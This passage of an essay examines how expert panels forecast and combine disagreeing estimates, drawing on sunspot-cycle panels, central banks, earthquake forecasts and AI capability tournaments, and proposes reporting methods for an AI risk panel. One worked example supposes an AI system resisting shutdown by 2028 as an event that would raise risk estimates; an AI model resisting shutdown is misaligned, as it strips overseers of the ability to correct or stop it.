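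Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted a breakthrough of this kind in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". One success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of Schmidt's judgement, as with the solar forecasts that landed closest to a peak. AI executives also have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, so a fair score would have to include their forecasts from slower years.

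Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so the compromise was wrong, much as an average of the two Cycle 24 camps would have been. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a system improves at a steady rate, moving from 2% to 4% on a test takes about as much progress as moving from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects 10% to become 12% will be far too low.

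Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The forecast for the use of AI at work was too low, but by much less than the forecasts for mathematics. Revenue may even be below Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026.

### From capability to risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the most accurate forecasters in its tournament held different views about long-term risks. Correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of each long-term risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

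The test was fairly weak because only 38 questions had answers, and many of those concerned events that nearly everyone expected not to happen. Luck therefore explains much of the difference between forecasters' scores, and it could easily hide a real link between accuracy and good judgement about risk.

A simple calculation shows why errors about capability tell us little about the size of the risk. Suppose that an existential catastrophe can happen only if someone builds very powerful AI. Then

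chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if powerful AI exists.

Both groups in the 2024 study put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics' 0.12% estimate of catastrophe therefore implies a chance of about 0.13% if powerful AI is built, and the concerned group's 20% implies about 22%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe. Benchmark scores and olympiad medals are evidence about whether powerful AI will arrive, and a sceptic who became certain that it would arrive would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

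The calculation leaves out speed, which the LEAP experts think matters a great deal. Take an expert who accepts the LEAP medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and ignore anything in between. With a 20% chance of rapid progress, the expert's estimate for 2100 is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

If recent results persuade the expert to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the estimate becomes 6.8%. Having underestimated capability is therefore a good reason for this expert to nearly double the estimate. But the increase depends entirely on the 2% and the 10%, and no result so far has tested either figure. Someone who thinks early accidents will prompt strong rules could see the same results and raise the estimate much less.

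Conditional forecasts like these are also hard to check, because only one of the two worlds will exist. If progress is rapid, nobody will learn whether 2% was right for the slow world. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting systems. Those systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but Alexander worries about how quickly that skill fades on other types. The same doubt applies to human superforecasters, who earn the title on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Estimating the probability of extinction by 2100 is a very different task.

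The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one on how fast AI develops, but it will not settle whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% was the better estimate of the chance of extinction from AI.

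## Whether the consensus or the minority did better

Among the panel forecasts that have come due, neither the consensus nor the minority was reliably better. In the twelve cases below, the consensus or majority came closest three times, a dissenting minority twice, and the historical baseline five times.

| Case | Consensus or majority | Minority or outside dissent | Historical baseline | Outcome | Closest | Outcome in panel's range? |
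|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 22, 1989 (Version 1) | 200 | none recorded | 110 | 159 | consensus | no known range |
| Cycle 22, 1990 revision (Version 1) | 170 | peak already past, so about 159 | 110 | 159 | minority | no known range |
| Cycle 23 (Version 1) | 160 | none; unanimous | 115 | 121 | baseline | no |
| Cycle 24, 2007 (Version 1) | 90 (six votes) | 140 (five votes) | 115 | 82 | majority | yes |
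| Cycle 24, 2009 (Version 1) | 90 | some dissent, no figure | 115 | 82 | consensus | yes |
| Cycle 25 (Version 2) | 115 | none recorded inside; 233 outside, later 184 | 179 | 161 | baseline | no |
| Fed, inflation in 2022, projected December 2020 | 1.9% | highest submission 2.2% | just over 3% | 5.5% | baseline | no |
| Bank of England, four votes with large minorities, 2025–26 | no change | a cut or a rise | – | next decision followed the minority twice | neither | – |
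| Riksbank, 2010–13 | higher interest rates | lower interest rates | – | inflation near zero, rate cut to zero | minority | – |
| Parkfield earthquake by early 1993 | over 90% | none in the minutes; 60% and 32% outside, published later | 31% | no earthquake | baseline | no |
| San Andreas system, three regions, 1988–2018 | 50–60% each | none recorded | 30–40% each | no forecast earthquake | baseline, slightly | – |
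| Four AI results, 2022 tournament | no consensus; superforecasters 10% | domain experts 25% | – | all four happened | domain experts | – |

The Version 1 and Version 2 rows can't be compared with each other. The forecasts for the Nankai Trough, nuclear sites and AI catastrophes are missing because there are no outcomes to score them against yet.

A panel listed as "none recorded" may still have had dissenters. Only the Cycle 23 panel is known to have been unanimous. The Cycle 25 panel may well have had a minority whose forecast was never made public. Any count of how often minorities are right leaves out those that went unrecorded, which may have done better or worse than the recorded ones.

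### When each side was right

Both minorities that were clearly right could check their views against new data. In 1990 the smoothed sunspot number already showed a high point in July 1989, and Svensson had new inflation figures each time he dissented at the Riksbank. Neither case shows that a minority can beat a panel when forecasting years ahead without such data.

The Cycle 24 majority was right, but it deserves little credit because it won by only one vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, on which *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) builds a model of group discussion, says that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than a single voter if each is right more often than not. But a close vote cancels most of that advantage. If each panellist had a 60% chance of choosing the right camp, a 6–5 result would favour the majority by 1.5 to 1, the same as one panellist's opinion, because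 five votes on each side cancel out. A 9–2 result would favour it by 17 to 1. Even after the panel settled on the smaller cycle, its lead NASA representative, Pesnell, admitted that "none of our models were totally correct", according to *NASA Releases New Predictions for Solar Cycle 24*, from the amateur radio association ARRL.

The terminator team was right that Cycle 25 would be stronger than the panel expected, but its first forecast of the peak sunspot number was 72 too high, while the panel's was 46 too low. Dissenters can also be too cautious. The highest Fed submission for 2022 was in the right direction but 3.3 percentage points too low, and Todd's 32% forecast for FrontierMath was well below the 94% that AI systems reached.

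The remaining failures were those of the Cycle 23 panel, the Fed's policymakers in 2020 and the council that endorsed the Parkfield forecast. None of these groups had a recorded minority whose forecast proved right.

The table is weak evidence about panels in general. Counting the repeated rows for Cycles 22 and 24 once each, seven of its cases have both a consensus and a baseline, and the baseline did better in five. If the two were equally good, the baseline would do better in five or more of seven cases about 23% of the time. The cases are also not independent. Hathaway and Thompson sat on both the 1996 and 2007 solar panels, and Biesecker chaired or co-chaired the last two. The cases are not a random sample either, because failed forecasts, such as the one that made Parkfield famous, attract more study than successful ones.

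### What averaging can fix

A simple identity explains much of the pattern. For any group of forecasts and any outcome,

squared error of the mean forecast = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) credits the result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and derives it in a few lines. Each member's error is the error of the mean plus that member's distance from the mean. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives the squared error of the mean, plus the average squared distance from the mean, plus a cross term that is zero because the distances add up to zero.

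The eleven Cycle 24 votes show how it works. Treat each member as forecasting their camp's figure, and take the actual peak of 81.9:

- The mean forecast was (6 × 90 + 5 × 140) / 11 = 112.7. It missed by 30.8, and 30.8² is about 950.
- Six members missed by 8.1 and five by 58.1. The average of their squared errors is (6 × 65.6 + 5 × 3,375.6) / 11, or about 1,570.
- Six forecasts were 22.7 below the mean and five were 27.3 above it. Their variance is about 620.

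So 1,570 − 620 = 950. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that the identity also holds when members have unequal weights. With the panel's confidence-weighted count of 5.8 to 5.2, the calculation becomes 1,630 − 623 = 1,007. This result is slightly worse because the large-cycle camp gained weight.

*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the identity guarantees only that the mean's squared error is no greater than the members' average squared error. It doesn't guarantee that the mean beats most members, and here six of the eleven did better than the mean. Averaging also didn't reduce the absolute error. The mean missed by 31, and the members missed by 31 on average, because both camps' forecasts were too high.

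Averaging works best when forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose two forecasts are 100 and 140, so their variance is 400. If the outcome is 115, their average squared error is 425, and averaging the forecasts removes 400 of it, or 94%. If the outcome is 160, both forecasts are too low and their average squared error is 2,000. Averaging still removes 400, but that is only 20% of the error, because most of it is shared.

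The same calculation gives very different results for real groups of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of mean | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 25: panel's 115 and terminator team's 233 | 3,650 | 3,481 | 169 | 95% |
| Cycle 24: eleven votes | 1,570 | 620 | 950 | 39% |
| Cycle 23: six classes of method | 1,758 | 645 | 1,113 | 37% |
| Cycle 25: four physical models | 2,732 | 182 | 2,550 | 7% |
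| Fed: inflation in 2022, projected December 2020 | about 13 | at most 0.12 | about 13 | about 1% at most |

The average of the Cycle 25 panel's forecast and the terminator team's was 174, which was 13 too high but closer to the actual value than the historical baseline. In 2020, though, nobody had a good reason to give one outside team half the weight, and averages of the whole field came to only about 130.

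The four physical models better represent the evidence a panel would have had. Nandy lists their forecasts as 118, 125, 110 and 89, and treats the convergence of such forecasts as a sign of progress in understanding the Sun. All four forecasts were too low by at least 36, and at least three of the models were the same kind of surface flux transport model.

Shared errors limit how much accuracy a panel gains by adding forecasters. Suppose twelve forecasters each typically miss by 40. If their errors are unrelated, their mean typically misses by 12. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean's typical miss is 29, and adding more forecasters cannot bring that below 28.

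Recruiting people with unusual views doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate. *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) points out that, of two combinations whose members have the same average error, the more diverse one is more accurate. But making a group more diverse usually changes its average error too. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises advocates of diversity for overlooking this. If a twelfth voter on the Cycle 24 panel had forecast 300, the variance would have risen fivefold, but the mean would have missed by 46 instead of 31.

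*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) notes that researchers have generalised the identity from squared error to other scores, including the log score. For example, the pooled distribution for Cycle 24 had a log score of −4.15, while the eleven members' own curves averaged −5.63.

### Weighting forecasters by their records

In practice, plain averages of forecasts are hard to beat, even with averages that give more weight to methods with better records. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *The Simulacrum* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the error in estimating the best weights often cancels the gain from using them. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites work by Elliott and Liao showing that the gain can be small even if the weights are known exactly. Their analysis assumes that the individual forecasts are unbiased, but the forecasts for Cycle 25 plainly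 were biased.

Hathaway's table of past errors, which Biesecker reproduces, allows a small test. Weight each method by the inverse of its average squared error in earlier cycles, so that a method with half the typical error gets four times the weight, and then forecast the next cycle:

| Cycle | Weighted by record | Equal weights | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 13 too low | 21 too low | 41 too high |
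| 23 | 31 too high | 19 too high | 39 too high |

The average weighted by past record was the more accurate of the two for Cycle 22 and the less accurate for Cycle 23, when Thompson's method got 39% of the weight and then had its worst miss. Two cycles are too few to show which average is better, and the test makes both look better than they should because researchers devised some of the methods after the early cycles were over. The result also depends on which methods go into the average. An equally weighted average of the panel's own six classes missed Cycle 23 by 33.

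*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites evidence from Kameda and colleagues that weighting people by relative expertise can improve a group's accuracy. But solar forecasters get a new result only about every eleven years, so their track records are too short to separate expertise from luck.

### What discussion adds

Panels also debate, which can make the members more accurate without improving the panel's forecast. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the identity before and after people influence one another:

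change in members' average squared error = change in the mean's squared error + change in the variance.

If the Cycle 24 panel had compromised on 113 in 2007, its members' average squared error would have fallen from 1,570 to 950. The mean forecast would have stayed the same, so the whole improvement would have come from removing the variance among members' forecasts. The minority's forecasts would have become more accurate and the majority's less accurate.

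Discussion improves the panel's forecast only if it moves the mean towards the truth, and experiments show that it can. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI models looked at photographs of 14 jars, which held from 38 to 589 plastic disks, and estimated the number in each. They answered alone, then discussed in groups and agreed on an estimate. The squared error of the agreed estimates was 0.164, against 0.195 for the plain average of each group's estimates, a reduction of 16%. Discussion helped the models more than merely influencing one another's answers did. The results match those of human experiments from 2018 and 2026.

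Counting disks is a favourable case because the evidence is visible. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) is closer to what panels do. Its AI forecasters worked in groups of three, made up of either different models or copies of one model, and answered 202 questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament before and after discussion. In the mixed groups whose members all had the same information, discussion improved the log score by 0.020, about 4%. Groups of identical models did not benefit. Such groups are an extreme case of a panel whose members share their data and training.

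In the simulations in *You All Need to Hear This*, the benefit of discussion depends on how people acquire their evidence and how varied that evidence is at the start, because discussion helps by bringing scattered knowledge together. The study also cites observations that discussion can amplify biases and lead groups away from the truth. Solar panellists mostly study the same sunspot and magnetic records, so they have less scattered evidence to bring together than doctors who had each seen different patients would.

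The pressure to agree may also matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* distinguishes groups that must reach a consensus from groups whose members hear one another and then decide individually. It also cites a 2019 finding that social influence made politically divided crowds more accurate and less polarised. The records of the Cycle 25 panel, which had to agree, and the 2022 AI tournament, whose participants did not, do not show whether discussion moved the group's mean closer to the truth.

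### Leaning on the recent past

A common explanation for shared errors is that panels expect the near future to look like the recent past. Foxon suggested this for solar forecasts, and the official panels' record partly supports it.

| Cycle | Previous cycle's peak | Panel's forecast | Average of earlier cycles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (Version 1) | 164 | 200 | 110 | 159 |
| 23 (Version 1) | 159 | 160 | 115 | 121 |
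| 24 (Version 1) | 121 | 90 or 140 | 115 | 82 |
| 25 (Version 2) | 116 | 115 | 179 | 161 |

Two of the forecasts were within two sunspots of the previous peak. In three of the four cycles, the panel's forecast was on the same side of the long-run average as the previous cycle. The exception was Cycle 24, when the majority forecast a weak cycle after three above-average ones. Chance alone would produce at least three matches out of four about 31% of the time.

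The Cycle 23 panel provides the most direct evidence. It favoured recent strong cycles in its sunspot forecast and also relied on them to forecast magnetic storms. The storm forecast required an estimate of the size of Cycle 24, which was more than a decade away. Joselyn and colleagues assumed 150, "a reasonable estimate in view of the sequence of recent cycles", but Cycle 24 peaked at 82.

The cause is harder to identify for Cycle 25, because the polar magnetic field alone would have led the panel to predict a near repeat of Cycle 24.

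Whether it is a mistake to rely on the last cycle depends on whether neighbouring cycles resemble each other. Nandy finds no discernible pattern in their size from one cycle to the next. If that is right, a forecast that repeats the last cycle will typically miss by about 1.4 times as much as one that uses the long-run average, because it adds the last cycle's random variation to the next one's. Karak describes a slow rise and fall in cycle strength over about 98 years, which would make neighbouring cycles somewhat alike. Repeating the last peak would have missed Cycle 22 by only 5, but each of the next three by about 40.

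The Fed's low forecasts in 2020 fit the same explanation, since they followed a long period of low inflation. But policymakers assume a policy that meets their 2% target, so they would probably have projected about 2% for 2022 even after a decade of higher inflation. This case therefore doesn't show whether habit or that assumption kept the forecasts low.

Forecasters of AI capabilities made the opposite mistake. Todd forecast a pace between the old trend and the faster new one, and he would have been more accurate if he had given more weight to the recent past.

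## How an AI risk panel could report and combine disagreement

Panel members often make the same mistakes, which no method of combining their answers can remove. A panel still has to decide how to combine the answers and how much disagreement to publish. These choices matter more for AI risk than for sunspots or interest rates, because estimates of AI risk differ by factors of a hundred or more.

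Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The median is 2%, the mean is 10.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3%. Readers given only the median couldn't tell this panel from one whose five members had all said 2%, and readers given only the mean wouldn't know that one member's estimate accounted for about three quarters of it.

### Three ways to combine five answers

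The geometric mean of odds works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The panel converts each of its n answers to odds, multiplies them together, takes the nth root and converts back:

o = p / (1 − p), O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), pooled probability = O / (1 + O).

For the five experts, O is 0.0238, which gives 2.3%. The table shows what happens when one expert changes an answer.

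| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 10.5% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Lowest answer falls to exactly zero | 10.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Middle answer rises from 2% to 5% | 11.1% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Highest answer rises from 40% to 80% | 18.5% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Highest answer falls from 40% to 10% | 4.5% | 2% | 1.6% |

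The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for it with an example in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener doesn't know which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is the mean, 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The mean is also the figure to multiply by the size of the loss to get the expected loss, but only if the experts deserve equal weight, which was the difficulty with the outlying expert in the nuclear-site studies.

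The difference between estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 substantially affects the geometric mean of odds but barely changes the mean. The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. If all five experts agree that a discovery should triple the odds, tripling the pooled odds turns 2.3% into 6.7%, and so does pooling after each expert triples their own odds. With the mean, tripling the pooled odds gives 26%, but averaging the experts' updated estimates gives 20%. The gap arises because, if one expert is right and the others are wrong, the discovery also makes the experts with high estimates more credible, and averaging with equal weights leaves that out.

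The method has a serious flaw for AI risk. A single answer of zero makes the whole result zero, and the 2022 tournament received seven such answers. Even without zeros, a member who changes an estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 on a whim more than halves the panel's combined estimate.

In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared the methods using about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. This is good evidence for similar questions. But when every answer lies between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds rarely differ by more than three percentage points, so such tests provide little evidence about how to combine estimates as far apart as 0.1% and 40%.

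The median is stable enough to be a reasonable headline figure, but it would be 2% whether the most worried expert said 3% or 99%. The mean is a better guide to decisions about AI risk, because the experts mostly disagree about whether powerful AI would be dangerous at all, and at most one side can be right. A panel that expects its members' errors to be mostly noise should prefer the geometric mean of odds.

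### Pushing the answer away from 50%

Some statisticians move a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2.5, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 89%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why an average of forecasts can be too close to 50%. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so a random error in a forecast near either end tends to pull the average towards 50%, though this doesn't affect the median. Forecasters also know that they have seen only part of the evidence, so each is more cautious than the group as a whole needs to be.

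The size of the adjustment should depend on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Someone with all three clues would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³ = 12.7, or about 93%. If all three had found the same clue, the right answer would still be 70%.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for its model of forecasters with partly different information, that making the combined forecast slightly more extreme is more likely to help than to hurt. It also shows that doing so can make a forecast worse. This happened on 847 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where raising the geometric mean of odds to the power 2.5 worsened its average log score from −0.370 to −0.386. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event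 Forecasts* (2017) examines when a panel should instead make its average less extreme.

For AI risk the adjustment can give absurd results. A power of 2.5 turns the five experts' 2.3% into about 1 in 11,500, which is lower than any of them gave. The method assumes that someone with no evidence would say 50%, and few people would start there for a global catastrophe. With a starting point of 1%, the experts' 2.3% would be evidence of unusual danger, and the same adjustment would raise it to 7.9%. An AI panel would have to justify its starting point and estimate how much evidence its members share. Since most members have read the same papers and test results, the panel should probably leave the pooled figure unadjusted.

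### A range that includes what the models leave out

The Cycle 25 panel published a margin of ±10 that probably measured how closely its members agreed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, had a related problem in 2007. The summary of its Fourth Assessment Report projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, based on models that left out rapid changes in how the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets flow.

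*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007), published in Science, criticised the sea level range. The range's upper limit was lower than in the previous assessment, although fast ice flow had already affected sea level over the previous 15 years. The previous summary had given a number for West Antarctica's possible contribution, but the new one did not mention the ice sheet. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the omission reflected a lack of consensus, because recent observations had shown that the ice models were inadequate. The panel could instead have asked individual experts for their estimates.

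They compared the omission to one in the ozone assessments of the 1970s and 1980s, which relied on models of chemical reactions between gases. Most researchers had discounted other reactions that turned out to be essential. A few scientists were concerned, but the assessments played down the problem until the report of an ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985.

In a letter to Science, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), Solomon and colleagues called several of these statements misleading and pointed out that the summary described the ice-sheet uncertainty in words. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that numbers grab readers' attention, that people often ignore qualifications, and that public discussion frequently cited the 59 centimetres with no caveat.

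The IPCC did disclose the gap. In the full text, its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) states that there is "no consensus" about what dynamical changes could occur in the Antarctic ice sheet. But a lack of consensus about a process is a reason to widen a range, and the IPCC's range became narrower. An AI panel would make the same mistake if it published a narrow range for one kind of accident and mentioned in a footnote that it had left out deliberate misuse.

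Later research suggests that the panel's working methods contributed. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, found that IPCC authors had become less certain about West Antarctica partly because of new information and partly because of how the IPCC selected people and how they worked together in writing groups. Oppenheimer was also an author of the original criticism, so the study is not independent support. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist who expected sea level to rise by more than a metre under high emissions, wrote that he could not name a glaciologist who agreed in public, although many had seemed deeply concerned in private. If Hansen was right, a private vote would have recorded a minority view missing from the published literature.

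Nobody can score the 2007 range until 2100, and Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, reports that the IPCC still had low confidence in 2021 about whether Antarctica would add substantially to sea-level rise. The criticism of the method does not depend on how much the sea rises. For the five experts, a range narrower than 0.1% to 40% would misrepresent what they know, even though one that wide hardly helps anyone who wants a single number.

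### Publishing every member's forecast

The simplest remedy is to publish every answer. A reader who has all five can calculate any average, see whether the answers cluster, and check how much the average depends on one person. The Federal Reserve's dot plot shows each policymaker's forecast, but without names or reasons.

Publishing members' names with their estimates lets outsiders track each member's record and makes it harder to submit an extreme number for effect. It also exposes members to pressure from employers, governments and campaigners. Many AI specialists work for AI companies or depend on them for funding, so a named member might shade an estimate in either direction. Anonymity protects members less on a panel of nine than on one of several hundred, because colleagues on a small panel can often guess who gave the highest figure.

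A compromise is to give each member a permanent letter. Readers could then see, for example, that Member C had moved from 5% to 2% over two years and had done well on short-term questions, without knowing who Member C was. The panel could release the names after ten years, as the Fed does.

### Publishing rival models side by side

When members disagree because they use different theories, a panel can publish a result for each theory. Japan's earthquake committee did this for the Nankai Trough, so readers could see that the results differed because of the choice of method. A list of members' forecasts would not have shown this.

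A panel can report how many members favour each model, which gives readers at least rough weights and avoids most of the confusion that the Japanese figures caused. This works only if the models produce numbers. Many arguments about AI risk do not, and a panel that required every view to be expressed as a model might drop whichever was hardest to express that way.

Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested a more ambitious approach, in which smaller groups or even competing teams write short reports on particular problems. Having two AI risk teams work separately would show how much a result depends on who is on the team. It would also cost twice as much, and both teams would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

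### Recording the minority's reasons

Readers cannot tell from a forecast alone why a panelist disagrees with the others. If the panel also prints the dissenters' reasons, readers can judge whether the dissenters have evidence that the others lack. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts that asked how familiar they were with safety research and how particular arguments changed their views. A panel could ask its members the same questions and print the answers beside their forecasts.

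Allowing experts to dissent does not ensure that their dissent is recorded. Hulme notes that IPCC procedures allow formal minority reports on the summaries for policymakers, but that authors rarely use them. In the foreword to the first assessment, in 1990, co-chair John Houghton acknowledged a minority of opinions "which we have not been able to accommodate". Hulme reports the objection that opponents can use a published minority view to attack the authority of the whole report. Other scholars reply that officially recognised minority views make a panel more credible because they show that the procedure was fair, and that courts keep their authority without unanimous rulings.

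The UN's scientific panel on AI has already faced this choice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) proposed two-thirds votes where consensus failed, and notes of dissenting opinions. The panel has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements, but its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), presents a "broad consensus" of its 40 members and adds that none of them is expected to endorse every point.

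Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel smoothed over its members' disagreements. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the project. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and present competing views with the basis for each and the panel's confidence in it. Readers could score the two sides only if the panel gave its confidence as probabilities.

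Minority reports can also reward extreme forecasts. A member who says 2% when the others say 1% gets no attention, while one who says 60% gets a section of the report and probably interviews. Three rules would help. Every member should write the same number of words, including those in the majority. Anyone who writes a minority statement should give a probability. And the panel should reprint each member's earlier forecasts, so that someone who has predicted disaster or safety every year has to explain that record.

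### Stating what would change each camp's mind

The two Cycle 24 camps told their chair what would make them concede, but some of their conditions were too vague to settle anything. An AI panel can do better by attaching a date and two numbers to each condition. For the numbers to be consistent, a member's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would give after each outcome, weighted by the chance of that outcome.

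Take a member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.75%. The member gives a 10% chance that some AI system will resist being shut down by 2028, and would raise the forecast to 3% if one did. The forecast if none did must then be 0.5%:

0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.75%.

A panel member is being inconsistent if they say they would raise their risk estimate sharply after an event but would not lower it at all if the event didn't happen.

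Such conditions may resolve very little of the disagreement. The best question that the sceptics and the concerned experts found in the 2024 study was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Even so, if a panel can't find any observation on which its camps differ, it has learned that more data of the usual kind won't help. Members also tend to reinterpret a condition once it is met, which is harder to do quietly if the panel has printed the revised forecast in advance.

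### Setting dates for updates

An AI panel should revise its forecasts sooner than the Cycle 25 panel, which left its forecast unchanged for nearly four years. The UN's AI panel plans to update its report during the year and to publish short briefs on new developments.

Frequent updates have drawbacks. Members may follow the news, or move towards their colleagues' views each time they see the results. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought that the IPCC's full assessments drained participants and distracted them from research, and that one a decade might be enough. A decade is far too long for AI. Short updates every six months and a longer review every two years would be more practical, with an extra round whenever one of the stated conditions is met. Members should submit new forecasts before they see anyone else's, and old forecasts should stay public so that nobody can claim skill by comparing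 a new forecast with someone else's older one.

### Including questions that resolve soon

No one will be able to score a forecast for 2100 in time to use the result, so a panel also needs questions that resolve within a year or two. The 2022 tournament included such questions, but its results give reason not to rely on them to judge forecasts of long-term risk.

Weighting members by accuracy, as Cooke's method does, needs many resolved questions. Suppose one forecaster gives a class of events a 10% chance, another gives them 25%, and 25% is right. After about 25 independent questions, the record should favour the better forecaster by 10 to 1. If the forecasts are 1% and 2%, and 2% is right, reaching the same odds takes about 590 questions. A panel therefore can't use questions about rare harms to tell good forecasters from bad ones within a few years. It could use questions about more common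 events, but those test a different skill. For now, an AI panel should publish its members' scores and weight them equally.

### How readers react to disagreement among experts

Panels often worry that admitting disagreement will cost them public trust, and experiments give that worry limited support. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. In these experiments, telling people that experts disagreed often reduced their belief in a claim or the claim's credibility, and never increased either. Giving a numerical range or a probability had either positive effects or none.

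Other experiments also find that people dislike conflict more than uncertainty. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, participants rated sources as less credible when the information conflicted than when it was ambiguous, across marketing, gambling, investment and medical examples. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people trust a source less when half the experts assert a link and half deny it than when all agree that the matter is uncertain.

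However, the effects are small. A later meta-analysis of 71 studies with 62,895 participants found that reporting disagreement made attitudes towards the message less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations and had no significant effect on credibility. Numerical ranges also made attitudes slightly less favourable, though this result came from only three studies. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, and found that uncertainty expressed in words slightly reduced trust, while numerical ranges did not.

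Who dissents matters too. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with a little over 100 people, in which readers saw a scientific claim followed by someone who disagreed. Readers trusted the original expert more when the dissenter lacked relevant expertise. They would therefore, sensibly, lose more trust in a panel's majority when a panel member dissents than when an unqualified critic does.

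Most of these studies count a fall in belief as a bad result. That is reasonable for vaccines or climate change, where a few dissenters can make a well-established finding look doubtful. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which describing scientific agreement as 80% instead of 98% reduced support for environmental policy. But experts disagree widely about AI risk, so readers who become less sure after learning this understand the situation better. None of these experiments tested whether people made better decisions.

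The results still suggest how to word a split forecast. A panel can usually agree on the range of its members' answers even when it can't agree on one answer. Writing "All nine members accept that informed estimates run from 0.2% to 20%" is as honest as writing "the panel is deadlocked", and the experiments suggest readers will trust it more.

### When a government picks the convenient number

A government that dislikes regulation could quote the lowest forecast in a split report, and a campaigner could quote the highest. Publishing one number wouldn't prevent this, because both can already choose between published estimates of 0.12% and 20%. A split report would at least show the figures together.

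A panel can also show which decisions depend on the disagreement. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth and would cost 0.5% of what the catastrophe would cost. The rule is worth having if

chance of catastrophe × 0.1 > 0.005, or a chance above 5%.

Two of the five experts would support the rule on that basis. The mean of 10.5% is also above the threshold, but the median and the geometric mean of odds are below it. If the rule cost only 0.03% of the loss, the threshold would be 0.3%. Four of the five experts would then support the rule, all three combined figures would be above the threshold, and a minister could no longer use the disagreement as a reason for delay.

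### A specimen summary

The panel, the question and the figures below are all invented. The nine members gave their forecasts privately, discussed them, and then forecast again.

> **Chance of a mass-casualty AI accident before 2037**
>
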